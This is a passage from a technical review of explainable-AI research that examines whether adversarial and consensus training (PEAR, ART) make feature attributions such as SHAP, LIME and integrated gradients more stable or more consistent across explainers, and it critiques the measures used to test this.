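In the doctoral thesis *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, Swamy (2025) trained networks on the same data with different random seeds to predict from students' weekly clicks and quiz activity whether they would pass a course. Five networks with the same architecture and similar accuracy could have very different feature importances. In a signal processing course, the time a student spent on videos in week 10 had an importance of 0.34 for one network and 0 for another.

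Those scores come from the Contrastive Explanation Method, which looks for the smallest change in a student's record that would change the prediction. Swamy tried two forms of adversarial training, one that perturbs each training example in a single step and another that uses 40 smaller steps. For the contrastive method, both reduced the variation between seeds in some courses and made little difference in others. In the signal processing course, they also cut the share of features with noticeable importance from 18% to 5%. That may explain part of the drop in variation, because a feature that scores zero in every run doesn't vary.

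The improvement did not extend to LIME or SHAP. Across four online courses and two university courses that combined online preparation with classes, neither form of training clearly reduced their variation. Both forms increased the variation of both explainers in the linear algebra course. SHAP also became somewhat more variable in the signal processing course, as did LIME in a course on surveying and mapping.

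The linear algebra result is weak evidence because the course had only 214 students and the networks' balanced accuracy was between 0.63 and 0.67, where guessing gives 0.5. Networks this inaccurate may well rely on different features from one run to the next. The signal processing course had 5,629 students and an accuracy of 0.98 or more, so the lack of improvement there is harder to dismiss. But adversarial training only makes each network resist small changes to its input, so two networks trained from different seeds can both resist them and still use different features.

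### What carries over to networks trained on attributions

A simple model shows what gradient stability and SHAP stability have in common. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* analyses a network with a single layer, $f(x)=h(w\cdot x)$, and finds that curvature and the size of the weights control the stability of its gradient. Adding the Shapley bound for the same network gives

$$\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|\le\|w\|^2\,\sup|h''|\,\|\delta\|,\qquad |\varphi_i(x+\delta)-\varphi_i(x)|\le2\,\|w\|\,\sup|h'|\,\|\delta\|.$$

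Training that shrinks $w$ lowers both bounds, while training that reduces only the curvature $h''$ lowers just the first. The model can't be used to study the direction of gradient maps, because its gradient always points along $w$. It does suggest that whether stability transfers to SHAP depends on how a network meets an attribution objective.

The results for adversarially trained networks apply best to methods that also train predictions on perturbed images, such as ART and the version of Robust Attribution Regularization that includes adversarial training. The results apply least to the method of Ivankay and colleagues, which left the network's outputs easy to change, and LIME and KernelSHAP are computed from those outputs. Its correlation penalty does not prevent large changes in output, because multiplying every attribution by the same factor does not change the correlation.

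Even for the first group, the evidence that stability transfers to LIME and KernelSHAP is weak. Bansal and colleagues found a small gain for LIME, but only in consistency on an unchanged image. Khan and colleagues' gain for SHAP comes from limiting the whole function. Neither result shows that an attribution objective would have the same effect. Swamy's negative results do not show that it would fail, because they concern differences between networks.

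A direct test could use the income data from Meyer and colleagues and would take little computation. The data have six features, so calculating exact Shapley values with a fixed reference input needs only 64 outputs and has no sampling noise. Each Shapley value is a fixed weighted sum of those outputs, which an attacker can differentiate. An experimenter could train three networks with the same weight decay, one for stable integrated gradients, one adversarially and one in the ordinary way, and then attack the Shapley values of all three. LIME is also differentiable on images if the patches and the pattern of blanked patches are kept fixed, but every step of the attack then needs a gradient for each of about 1,000 partly blanked copies of the image.

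## Training two explainers to agree and checking the rest

In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) trained networks to make only two gradient-based explainers, the input gradient and integrated gradients, agree at the same input. They then checked whether other explainers, including LIME and SHAP, also agreed more. Their version of SHAP uses only the network's inputs and outputs, so it counts as perturbation-based. The experiment measures agreement, not stability, but it shows how far the effect of a gradient-based objective can extend to other explainers.

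In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named the problem of explainers disagreeing with each other. Of the data scientists they interviewed, 84% had run into conflicting explanations in their daily work. They proposed six measures of agreement. Four compare the top $k$ features of two attribution maps and count those that appear in both, with the same rank, with the same sign, or with the same rank and sign. The other two are rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement, which is the share of feature pairs that both explainers put in the same order.

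*Why do explanations fail?* (2024) describes some work that values disagreement between explainers as a source of diversity, and other work that treats it as evidence that the classifier isn't robust. On the second view, training for agreement could either make the classifier more robust or just remove a useful warning that it isn't.

### The consensus loss

Schwarzschild and colleagues call their method PEAR, for Post hoc Explainer Agreement Regularization. With $E_1$ and $E_2$ the two attribution maps and $\ell$ the usual cross-entropy loss, the objective should read

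$$L=(1-\lambda)\,\ell-\lambda\big[\mu\,s(E_1,E_2)+(1-\mu)\,p(E_1,E_2)\big].$$

Here $p$ is the Pearson correlation of the raw scores, and $s$ is the Spearman correlation of their absolute values. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much agreement matters relative to accuracy.

The published formula has a plus sign before the bracket, which would reward maps that disagree, because training minimises $L$. Agreement rose in the experiments, so the error is presumably only in the printed formula. The printed correlations also subtract the mean in the numerator but not in the denominator, so two identical rankings of seven features would give 0.2 instead of 1.

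Neither correlation is enough alone. Two maps with the same magnitudes but opposite signs have a Spearman correlation of 1 under this definition. Two maps with nearly equal scores can have a Pearson correlation close to 1 but quite different rankings. Most experiments use $\mu=0.75$.

Both explainers must be differentiable, which rules out ordinary LIME. Ranks aren't differentiable either, so training uses a smooth approximation to them.

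### Why a match favours straight functions

Schwarzschild and colleagues expected their choice of explainers to make the network more linear. In their argument, they omit the factor $x-b$ from integrated gradients and treat it as the average gradient $\bar g(x)$ on the line from the reference input $b$ to $x$.

Suppose the gradient equals this average at every point of one such line. Let $G(t)$ be the gradient at distance $t$ from $b$. Then

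$$t\,G(t)=\int_0^t G(s)\,ds.$$

Differentiating both sides gives $G(t)+t\,G'(t)=G(t)$, so $G'(t)=0$ and the gradient is constant along the line. If the gradient is also continuous at $b$, it is the same along every line from $b$, so the function is linear.

The loss requires less than this. Correlation ignores scale, so a function such as $h(w\cdot x)$ also satisfies it, even if $h$ bends sharply, because the gradient always points along $w$. Such a function has straight contour lines. This fits the paper's plots of the network's score on planes through three data points, where the contours tend to get straighter as $\lambda$ rises.

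The argument fails once the factor $x-b$ is included. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, point out that for a linear model $f(x)=w\cdot x$, the gradient and SmoothGrad return $w$, while standard integrated gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP return each weight multiplied by its input. For $w=(3,2,1)$ and $x=(1,2,5)$, the gradient is $(3,2,1)$ and integrated gradients from zero are $(3,4,5)$. The two methods rank the features in opposite orders even though the function has no curvature.

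### Agreement outside the loss

The experiments use three binary classification datasets: Bank Marketing, with six features, and California Housing and Electricity, with seven each. The networks have three hidden layers of 100 units.

On California Housing test data, pairwise rank agreement between the gradient and integrated gradients rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, neither of which is in the loss, rose from 56% to 79%. Seven features form 21 pairs, and unrelated rankings would agree on the order of half of them. SmoothGrad and LIME therefore went from agreeing on about 12 pairs, little better than chance, to between 16 and 17. Their Kendall's tau rose from 0.12 to 0.58.

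Agreement between LIME and SHAP also increased with $\lambda$ on all three datasets. On Electricity, every pair of explainers agreed more on all six measures.

The table gives test accuracy in percent, with $\lambda=0.5$ and $\mu=0.75$ for the consensus networks.

| Dataset | Linear model | Ordinary network | Consensus training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 74.4 | 79.1 | 79.0 |
| California Housing | 81.5 | 84.9 | 83.2 |
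| Electricity | 73.3 | 81.3 | 80.1 |

Consensus training lowers accuracy by less than two points on every dataset, but on California Housing that is half of the network's advantage over a linear model. Schwarzschild and colleagues treat the linear model's accuracy as the minimum acceptable, since anyone willing to accept it could use the linear model, which is easy to explain. With only Pearson correlation in the consensus term, accuracy on California Housing was 80.3%, below that minimum. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the consensus networks trained for 50 epochs and the ordinary ones for 30.

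### Adding features that mean nothing

The explainers might agree because the training made them all return the same uninformative map. To test this, Schwarzschild and colleagues doubled the number of features by adding random ones and counted how often an explainer ranked at least one of these in its top five. A random ranking would do so about 99% of the time. Each arrow goes from the percentage under ordinary training to the percentage under consensus training.

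| Explainer | Bank Marketing | California Housing | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 30.4 → 25.1 | 22.6 → 21.2 | 11.8 → 9.1 |
| SHAP | 17.1 → 12.0 | 8.7 → 20.4 | 16.0 → 9.5 |
| Input gradient | 1.1 → 0.1 | 0.0 → 1.4 | 4.0 → 1.7 |
| Input × gradient | 43.2 → 34.9 | 24.8 → 25.9 | 15.8 → 8.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 1.4 | 0.9 → 0.8 |
| SmoothGrad | 43.1 → 0.1 | 0.3 → 0.9 | 6.8 → 3.1 |

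No explainer got worse on Bank Marketing or Electricity, and SmoothGrad improved greatly on Bank Marketing. The paper's main example is LIME on Electricity, where the rate fell from 11.8% to 9.1%. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that the training does not corrupt the explanations.

The results on California Housing are less reassuring. The rate rose for five of the six explainers, and SHAP's more than doubled, to almost the same level as LIME's. Some of the extra agreement between SHAP and LIME on this dataset could therefore be on the wrong features. However, the trained network may actually have relied more on the random features, in which case SHAP reported them correctly.

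The control would also miss one kind of uninformative map. A network that gave every input the same ranking, with the real features on top, would pass the control and have perfect agreement. For a function such as $h(w\cdot x)$, that ranking would correctly describe the gradient, but a user would learn nothing from it about an individual case.

Judging by the table, the experiments probably left the factor $x-b$ out of integrated gradients, as the argument about linearity requires. Input × gradient often ranks a random feature highly, because a real feature whose value is close to zero gets a score close to zero whatever its weight. Integrated gradients with the factor should have the same weakness, but the rates for integrated gradients in the table are close to the plain gradient's.

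### Weight decay makes networks straighter without more agreement

Schwarzschild and colleagues measured how linear a network was by fitting a linear regression to its score on ten random planes through the data and taking the mean absolute error. On Electricity, the error fell as $\lambda$ rose. When they instead trained networks without the consensus term and increased weight decay, the error fell by a similar amount, but agreement between explainers hardly changed. They conclude that linearity alone is not enough to produce agreement.

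The error measure depends on scale, which weakens the control. Halving all of a network's scores halves the error but doesn't change any ranking or correlation, and weight decay tends to shrink scores. A fair measure would divide the error by the spread of the scores. Shrinkage can't be the only effect at the strongest setting, though, because accuracy fell from 81.3% to 76.9%, more than halfway to the linear model's 73.3%, and scaling the scores does not affect accuracy. That network probably did become simpler.

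Even so, Han and colleagues' remark makes the result less surprising. On a perfectly linear network, the gradient and SmoothGrad give one explanation, while LIME and KernelSHAP give another. Linearity could therefore explain closer agreement between the gradient and SmoothGrad, or between LIME and SHAP, but not the rise in agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, at least if LIME works by switching features on and off, as it does in Han and colleagues' analysis. They found the same two groups on a three-layer network trained to predict life expectancy.

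So consensus training must have changed something besides curvature. It may have widened the gaps between the features' scores. With $w=(3,2,1)$ and $x=(1,2,5)$, multiplying by the input reversed the order. With $w=(30,6,1)$, the products are $(30,12,5)$ and the order stays the same. A network that relies much more on some features than on others would give similar rankings under both groups of explainers, whether or not it was linear. Nobody has checked whether PEAR widens the gaps, though doing so would only require looking at the scores.

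*Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (2022) shows that a small change in importance scores can cause a large change in rank correlation. It also shows that two existing regularisers, designed to make attention explanations more faithful, increased agreement between explainers on two kinds of text classifier with little loss of performance. Neither regulariser compares explainers during training, so agreement can be increased without an explicit consensus term, even if weight decay does not increase it.

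### Agreement without stability

Schwarzschild and colleagues compared explainers at unperturbed test inputs and never attacked a map. Their results therefore don't show that any explainer became more stable. Even a network that meets the PEAR objective perfectly can have unstable maps. Take

$$f(y_1,y_2)=y_1+y_2+\tfrac12|y_1-y_2|$$

with reference input $(0,0)$. On one side of the diagonal the gradient is $(1.5,0.5)$, and on the other it is $(0.5,1.5)$. The line from the reference to any input off the diagonal stays on one side, so the gradient equals the average gradient exactly. But a tiny step across the diagonal reverses the ranking of both and turns them by 53 degrees.

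Any ReLU network without bias terms is an example. It satisfies $f(\alpha x)=\alpha f(x)$ for positive $\alpha$, so its gradient is constant along every line from zero. It therefore meets the PEAR objective perfectly, no matter how many kinks lie between one line and the next.

Still, the loss does discourage one kind of instability that training for stable integrated gradients can miss. In the earlier example $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+0.01\sin(1000x_1)+2x_2$, integrated gradients are stable while the gradient oscillates. The average gradient near $(1,1)$ is about $(1,2)$, but the gradient ranks the first feature higher at roughly seven in eight points there. A consensus loss would penalise that mismatch. Wider gaps between features would also help, since they make a ranking harder to overturn. It is reasonable to expect some gain in stability from PEAR, which an attribution attack on these small networks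 could easily measure.

Explainers can disagree for reasons other than instability, even when the model is a smooth function. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) traces disagreement to interactions and dependence between features. In its example, the model is $3X_1X_2+X_3+2X_4$, and $X_2$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. An explainer that scores $X_1$ alone averages over both values of $X_2$ and gives $X_1$ a score of zero, while one that removes $X_1$ from the complete input gives it a score of $3x_1x_2$.

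Their remedy splits the data into regions where the two explainers agree, here $X_2=1$ and $X_2=-1$, without changing the model. Laberge and Ahmad (2026) similarly prove in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping* that interactions between groups of features cause explainers to disagree, and they reduce the disagreement by choosing better groups. If such methods can remove much of the disagreement without retraining, then a rise in agreement after retraining is weak evidence that the network has become more robust.

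### Training maps towards a target

Other work trains a model to move one explainer's maps towards a target, and a second explainer can then be used to check whether the change is general. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) does this with language models. A model answers a multiple-choice question and then writes five explanations of its answer. An explainer scores the effect of the prompt's words on the answer and on each explanation. Training then teaches the model to prefer the explanation whose scores correlate best with the answer's over the one whose scores correlate worst.

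Admoni and colleagues found gains only with the explainer they used in training. For the smaller of two Llama models, training with integrated gradients raised the average correlation on a set of commonsense questions from 0.37 to 0.42 when measured with integrated gradients. When measured with LIME, the correlation went from 0.194 to 0.192. They take this to mean that the two explainers capture different notions of importance.

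A simpler reading is that the two explainers' rankings may be unrelated. When LIME and integrated gradients ranked the same five explanations, they put the same one first about 20% of the time, and their overlap in the top three was about 0.6. Admoni and colleagues call this moderate agreement, but two random rankings of five items would give the same figures. If the rankings are unrelated, there is no reason to expect training on one explainer's rankings to transfer to the other, whatever that training does to the model.

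Admoni and colleagues also argue that the training didn't exploit quirks of one explainer, because cosine similarity improved even though only rank correlation was in the objective. But both measures are computed from the same explainer's maps, so a quirk of that explainer could raise both.

The target can also be a map made by people. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) lists several methods that train a network's maps to match regions marked by hand, and notes that the marking is expensive. The neural harmonizer, described in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), applies this idea to ImageNet. It trained four networks, three convolutional and one transformer, to classify images and to match human importance maps where available. Human maps are imprecise, so the loss compares them with the network's maps at several coarser resolutions.

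Human maps could serve as a common reference for a transfer test. If two explainers' maps each have a correlation of at least $\rho$ with the same human map, their correlation with each other is at least $2\rho^2-1$. This lower bound is 0.62 when $\rho$ is 0.9, but only $-0.02$ when $\rho$ is 0.7, which is too low to be useful. The held-out explainer's map also needs to be compared with the human map, because a good match for the target explainer doesn't guarantee one for the held-out explainer.

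Singh and colleagues' experiment on bird photographs is close to this test, but it uses boxes around the birds instead of human importance maps. On ResNet-50, ART's large gain for gradient maps did not extend to class activation maps.

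## Tests that tell a changed function from a masked explainer

If stability improves in the target explainer but not in a held-out one, training may have masked the instability, or it may have smoothed the function near the images and left it unchanged elsewhere. A function simple enough to work out by hand shows what masking looks like.

### A steep step between flat ends

Take a network with one input that computes

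$$f(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-50(x-0.5)}},$$

and suppose that all the data lie near 0 or near 1. The gradient is $50f(x)(1-f(x))$. At $x=1$ it is about $7\times10^{-10}$, and it stays below $10^{-6}$ down to $x=0.9$, so gradient maps hardly change near the data. At $x=0.5$, where there are no data, the gradient is 12.5. SHAP with a reference input of 0 gives $x=1$ a score of $f(1)-f(0)$, which is almost exactly 1. The gradient map gives almost no importance to the only feature, although that feature accounts for the whole output.

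The output rises by 1 between 0 and 1, so the average slope is 1 whatever the function's shape, and flattening the ends makes the middle steeper. The straight line $f(x)=x$ classifies the same data with a slope of 1 everywhere. Its gradient is as stable as the step's, but a penalty on the gradient's size at the data is lower for the step.

SHAP is stable near the data too, since the score at $x=0.97$ is still 1. With two features it is not. Let

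$$f(x_1,x_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-25(x_1+x_2-1)}},$$

with data near $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. The gradient near $(1,1)$ is again tiny, and it always points along $(1,1)$. But the partial inputs $(x_1,0)$ and $(0,x_2)$ now lie in the middle of the step. Moving from $(1,0.97)$ to $(0.97,1)$ doesn't change the gradient's direction, and it moves integrated gradients only from $(0.51,0.49)$ to $(0.49,0.51)$. The Shapley values go from $(0.59,0.41)$ to $(0.41,0.59)$. If training produced stable gradient maps in this way, it would have masked the instability.

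The test's result depends on which model output the explainers use. The logit, which is the class score before it is converted to a probability, is $25(x_1+x_2-1)$ here. It is linear, so its Shapley values barely change. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) notes that research on attribution often leaves unclear whether a method explains logits or probabilities. In its tests, Grad-CAM and similar methods did better with probabilities, while methods like integrated gradients did better with logits. A transfer test should apply every explainer to the same output, because otherwise a change of output may look like a failure to transfer.

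### A term that no prediction depends on

Logits have a problem of their own. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function $q(x)$ to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged:

$$\frac{e^{f_i(x)+q(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)+q(x)}}=\frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}.$$

Adding the same function $q$ to every logit leaves the network's predictions, loss and loss gradient unchanged, but it changes the gradient of each logit from $\nabla f_i$ to $\nabla f_i+\nabla q$. Since $q$ can be any function, a network's predictions don't determine its logit maps.

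Suppose a classifier has two classes, with $f_2=0$, and the gradient of $f_1$ is $(1,0)$ on one side of a kink and $(0,1)$ on the other. A perturbation that crosses the kink rotates the gradient map by 90 degrees. Now suppose we add $q=100x_1+200x_2$ to both logits. The gradients of the first logit become $(101,200)$ and $(100,201)$, which differ by about a third of a degree, and the order of the features no longer changes. The predictions stay the same, but the map now reflects little except $q$.

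Held-out explainers would not reveal this if they were applied to the same logit. Integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and GradSHAP include the gradient of $q$, and LIME and KernelSHAP include $q$ itself because it is part of the output they analyse. Grad-CAM also changes if the network computes $q$ from its last feature maps.

Such a term can arise by accident. According to *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023), two training runs may produce networks with the same outputs and probability gradients but very different logit gradients. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates that people can also alter explanations deliberately without changing the predictions.

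Explaining log-probabilities removes the common term, because

$$\nabla\log p_i=\nabla f_i-\sum_j p_j\nabla f_j,$$

and $\nabla q$ cancels. In the example, the 90-degree turn reappears. Mehrpanah and colleagues used log-probabilities, so a common term can't explain their results. ART trains on logit gradients, where it could. Chen and colleagues' penalty uses the loss, so it does not affect $q$ at all. An unstable logit map on one of their networks could come entirely from $q$, in which case it would be no evidence against the training.

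Srinivas and Fleuret warn that the gradients of log-probabilities are close to zero for confident predictions, so a little noise can dominate them. Fine ripples also remain a problem.

ART's loss partly guards against adding the same term to every logit. Adding $\tfrac c2\|x\|^2$ to every logit leaves predictions unchanged but adds $cx$ to every class's gradient, so for large $c$ all the gradients resemble the image. This could bring a loss that rewarded only the correct class's resemblance close to its minimum. ART's loss also involves the strongest wrong class, so with a large common term it stays near $\log2\approx0.69$, well above its minimum of about 0.13.

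Singh and colleagues also trained a version of ART without the wrong class. It was nearly as stable as ART, with a top-$k$ intersection for integrated gradients of 91.25, compared with 92.90 for ART. Under an attack on its predictions, it was 35.95% accurate, while an ordinary network was 0% accurate. A common term cannot produce that difference in accuracy, so even this version changed the probabilities.

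### Looking beyond the gradient and beyond the images

The most obvious test is to run KernelSHAP, or LIME with fixed patches, on the probabilities of both the trained and the ordinary network. If the gain in stability carries over, the function has become steadier on partly blanked inputs. An objective on gradients near the images does not require this, so a masked explainer is unlikely. If SHAP's stability stays the same, the training may have worked only near the images, since the Shapley bound needs a limit on steepness at partly blanked inputs. The most suspicious result is that SHAP becomes less stable while the gradient map becomes more stable. This suggests that the variation moved to inputs the objective did not cover, as in the two-feature step.

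Another test measures the function between data points. The experimenter divides the steepest slope by the average slope along the line from one image to another, or to the reference input. A straight function has a ratio of 1, and the one-input step has a ratio of 12.5. Multiplying all outputs by a constant doesn't affect the ratio. If the ratio falls after training, the function has become straighter. If it rises while the gradients at the images shrink, training has moved the change in output away from the images and into the space between data points.

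The measurement needs a fine grid. The step's slope exceeds half its maximum on only 7% of the line, so ten evenly spaced points could miss it. Its second derivative peaks in magnitude at about 240 near $x=0.474$ and $x=0.526$ but is zero at the midpoint, where someone might look first. In a ReLU network, the experimenter has to compare gradients at neighbouring points instead of using the second derivative.

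A change in the function should also show in predictions on unfamiliar inputs. On CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise, Singh and colleagues' ordinary network was 49.16% accurate, the adversarially trained one 83.32% and ART 85.44%. On images with altered contrast, the accuracies were 87.63%, 57.86% and 56.69%, in the same order. ART clearly changed the function, raising accuracy on noisy images and lowering it on those with altered contrast, but adversarial training changed it in much the same way.

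### Longer attacks and attacks without gradients

Some defences against attacks on predictions work only because the attacker's gradients are useless, a problem known as gradient masking. The one-input step can mask gradients in 32-bit arithmetic. At $x=1$, its output rounds to exactly 1 and its gradient to exactly 0. An attacker allowed to move $x$ by 0.6 could change the prediction, but a search that follows the gradient stays at $x=1$ because a zero gradient gives it no direction. A search that compares outputs at randomly shifted inputs can succeed if its shifts are large enough.

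Singh and colleagues checked ART for this problem. Its accuracy was 37.58% under a 40-step attack, 37.42% with 100 steps and 37.18% with 500, so adding steps made little difference. A gradient-free attack, which estimates slopes from differences in output, left an accuracy of 44.7% on 1,000 images. If ART's gradients had been misleading, this attack should have done more damage than the gradient-based ones, but it did less. Perturbations built on other networks were weaker still, leaving ART 72.72% accurate when they came from the adversarially trained network and 88.45% accurate when they came from the ordinary one.

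These checks make it unlikely that ART's robust predictions are an artefact of the attack. They don't test its attribution maps, because an attack on the maps follows second derivatives rather than first. Judging by the targeted attack, the untargeted search probably missed larger changes to the maps.

The corresponding check for attribution maps would repeat the attack with more steps, several random starting points and a search that doesn't use derivatives. The attack should change the maps at least as much as random noise of the same size does. If the trained network's stability score falls towards the ordinary network's under the stronger search, the original gain came from a failed attack. If both scores fall by a similar amount, the gain stands, but both original scores were too high.

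Integrated gradients have a partial safeguard that plain gradients lack. By completeness, the scores at $x$ and $x+\delta$ sum to the output minus the same constant, so

$$|f(x+\delta)-f(x)|\ \le\ \|\mathrm{IG}(x+\delta)-\mathrm{IG}(x)\|_1 .$$

Singh and colleagues use this inequality to connect stable maps with robust predictions. If integrated gradients change little in absolute terms near an image, the score cannot change sharply there. It still can if only the gradient map is stable. The guarantee also doesn't hold when a test measures only the order of the attributions or the direction of the map.

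### Random features and accuracy

Schwarzschild and colleagues used random features as a control for PEAR. If these features rise in the ranking after training, either the map has become less informative or the network has started to use them. Shuffling the random features between inputs shows which. If the predictions change, the network uses those features and the map correctly marks them; otherwise, the map is wrong.

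Accuracy is the easiest check, and it can reverse the conclusions drawn from the others. When Mehrpanah and colleagues swapped in softplus after training, their ResNet-50 had an R of 0.00 but only 10% accuracy. They warn that a network may reach its maximum stability only after its accuracy has collapsed. With the same change, their ViT-B/16 had an R of 0.06, the lowest of any strategy, and 59% accuracy, eight points below the ordinarily trained network. A ranking by stability alone would have put the least accurate network first on both architectures.

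High accuracy doesn't rule out masking, however. A common term in the logits leaves accuracy exactly as it was.

### A changed function with less informative maps

Training can also make every explainer more stable by changing the function in a way that leaves less to explain. ART shows how. Suppose the gradient of the correct class's logit equalled the image exactly, everywhere in some region. The logit would then have to be

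$$f_y(x)=\tfrac12\|x\|^2+C,$$

because $x$ is the gradient of half its squared length. A perturbation $\delta$ would change the gradient map by exactly $\delta$, so the map would be as stable as the image itself, whatever evidence the network used to choose the class.

Stability would transfer perfectly to other explainers. Integrated gradients from a black image would give each pixel $x_i^2/2$, and so would exact Shapley values if the formula also held on partial inputs. But every map would show only where the image was bright, so a bright random pixel would get a high score. The evidence for the class would have to lie in the differences between this logit and the others, which a map of one logit doesn't show.

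ART rewards the gradient's direction but not its length, which still constrains the logit. If the gradient points along $x$, moving at right angles to $x$ leaves the logit unchanged. All images near $x$ with the same sum of squared pixel values get the same logit. The loss is lowest when the strongest wrong class's gradient points the opposite way, so software that displays absolute values would show identical maps for the two classes after normalisation.

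ART networks are far from this extreme. Singh and colleagues generated images by repeatedly adjusting random seeds to raise one class's logit. With a logit of $\tfrac12\|x\|^2+C$, this would only have made the seeds brighter, but the ART network produced pictures related to the class. Some of the resemblance to the class may come from the seeds, which they drew from a different distribution for each class.

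Part of ART's map stability seems to come from the alignment itself. Singh and colleagues trained a version whose perturbations raised the classification loss as well as the attribution loss. Accuracy under attack rose from 37.58% to 52.31%, but the stability of integrated gradients fell from 92.90 to 74.24 in top-$k$ intersection and from 91.76 to 77.86 in Kendall's tau. If ART's maps were stable only because the function was more robust, their stability should have risen with accuracy. This is a single comparison, though, and the two goals may have competed during training.

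An experiment by Srinivas and Fleuret suggests that clear gradient maps can contain a lot of information about images in general. They trained four networks on CIFAR-100, including an ordinary one and one with a penalty on the length of the gradient. They used each network's maps to choose the least important pixels, replaced those pixels with the image's average value, and measured the ordinary network's accuracy. It was more accurate when they used the gradient-penalised network's maps than when they used its own.

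They explain this by treating $e^{f_i(x)}$ as an unnormalized probability density for images of class $i$. The logit's gradient then shows what would make the image more typical of the class, which may not be what separates that class from others. A simpler possibility is that the ordinary network's maps were noisy and the other network happened to rely on similar pixels. In either case, a stable map that identifies background pixels well may not explain a particular network's decision well. Comparing maps of the log-probability for the correct class and for a plausible wrong class would show how much of the map concerns the choice between them.

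### Faults in the measurement

Attributions can differ because of the explainer rather than the network. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks that compute the same function, one on pixels scaled from 0 to 1 and the other on pixels scaled from −1 to 0. Their gradient maps are identical, but their integrated gradients differ when the reference is zero, because zero is black for the first network and white for the second. Using a black reference for both removes the difference, which no training could have done.

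Similarity measures can also be misleading. Kamath and colleagues found that random noise can look like a strong attack under top-$k$ intersection. Using an ordinary network, they compared integrated gradients for handwritten digits before and after adding the same noise pattern to every image. Only 59% of the top 100 pixels stayed in the top 100. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing, 53% did. On traffic signs and flowers, the noise left 93% in place. It could change a pixel by up to 0.3 of its range for the digits, 0.1 for the clothing and only 0.03 for the other two, so its size may explain much of the difference.

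Their remedy is to accept small shifts in position. Let $S$ and $T$ be the sets of top-$k$ pixels before and after the change, and let $N_w(S)$ be all pixels within $w$ rows and columns of a pixel in $S$. The two locality-aware measures are

$$\frac{|S\cap N_w(T)|}{k}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{|T\cap N_w(S)|}{k}.$$

For one attacked flower image, the ordinary top-1000 intersection was 0.14, while the locality-aware scores with $w=2$ were 0.62 and 0.40. If training improves only the ordinary score, it has mostly stopped the top pixels from shifting within the same area, but if it also improves the locality-aware scores, it has stopped the map from moving to other parts of the image as well.

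The new measures need a baseline because chance alone can give a high score. The flower images have 16,384 pixels. If both maps scattered their top 1,000 pixels at random, the ordinary intersection would be 0.06, but with $w=2$ the score would be about 0.79, since each top pixel now covers a square of 25 pixels. For ImageNet photographs and $w=3$, the chance score is about 0.62. Kamath and colleagues' ImageNet scores for gradient maps were 0.79 on the ordinary network and 0.72 on the adversarially trained one, so the gap may look small partly because the range between chance and a perfect score is narrow. The chance score is lower when the top pixels are clustered. Comparing maps of unrelated images from the same network would provide a suitable baseline for each case.

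Kamath and colleagues also built an attack aimed at a locality-aware measure, but it did less damage than the original attack, even by that measure. A successful search would have done at least as much damage on the measure it targeted, so high locality-aware scores may again reflect a weak attack.

They also asked people to compare maps of flower images, and report that 70% of the answers agreed with the locality-aware measure. An answer counted as agreement if the person saw no difference, found both maps relevant although different, or preferred the perturbed map. Only a preference for the original map counted towards top-$k$ intersection. Someone choosing at random between the maps would therefore support the locality-aware measure at least half the time.

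Grad-CAM poses another problem because its maps start on a coarse grid, with 7 × 7 cells for ResNet-50 and a 224 × 224 image. Mehrpanah and colleagues enlarge each map to the size of the image before comparing maps. Each cell then covers 1,024 pixels, so the top 1,000 pixels fill about one cell, and top-$k$ intersection depends heavily on which cell scores highest.

Sensitivity R has a different bias because Grad-CAM discards negative values, so even unrelated maps point in broadly similar directions. If the cells took independent random values between 0 and 1, R would average about 0.7, compared with about 1.4 for unrelated maps with positive and negative values. Grad-CAM can thus have a lower R than the input gradient without explaining the network better. A fair comparison would average the gradient map over the same 49 cells and then discard its negative values before computing R. If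 that made the two methods equally stable on an ordinary network, the grid and the missing negative values would explain Grad-CAM's advantage.

In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) try to separate the explainer's faults from the network's by redefining which inputs count as similar. An input qualifies if it is close to the original and the predicted class's logit differs by at most a set amount. They train a generator to produce such inputs for each image, then average the distance between the attribution maps of these inputs and the original's map.

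Their measure ranked the explainers in the same order on well-trained and badly trained networks. An older measure, which uses only nearby inputs with the same predicted class, ranked them differently on the two. On CIFAR-10, the older measure ranked integrated gradients last on the well-trained network and fourth on the badly trained one.

The order may be constant only because the measure doesn't rescale the maps, so an explainer whose scores are small will do well on any network. Using logits is also a drawback, because adding the same term to every logit would change which inputs qualify without changing any prediction. Keeping the output fixed does not remove the network's influence. Dombrowski and colleagues' attacks barely changed the outputs, but the maps changed because the function's level surfaces were curved.

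A measure designed to give the same ranking on good and bad networks can serve at most as a control in a transfer test. It could help to identify explainers that are unstable however the network was trained. Kiourti and colleagues' results also give a reason not to choose an explainer by stability alone. SmoothGrad was the second most stable explainer but had the lowest fidelity, meaning that its scores were the worst at predicting how the output changed when features were removed.

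### When agreement between explainers is evidence

*How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) sets out when agreement between explainers should increase trust. The methods must have the same goal and be prone to different errors, so that a shared mistake would be a coincidence. They must also give different explanations for clearly different models. Otherwise their agreement may be spurious, for example if both only outline the object in the picture.

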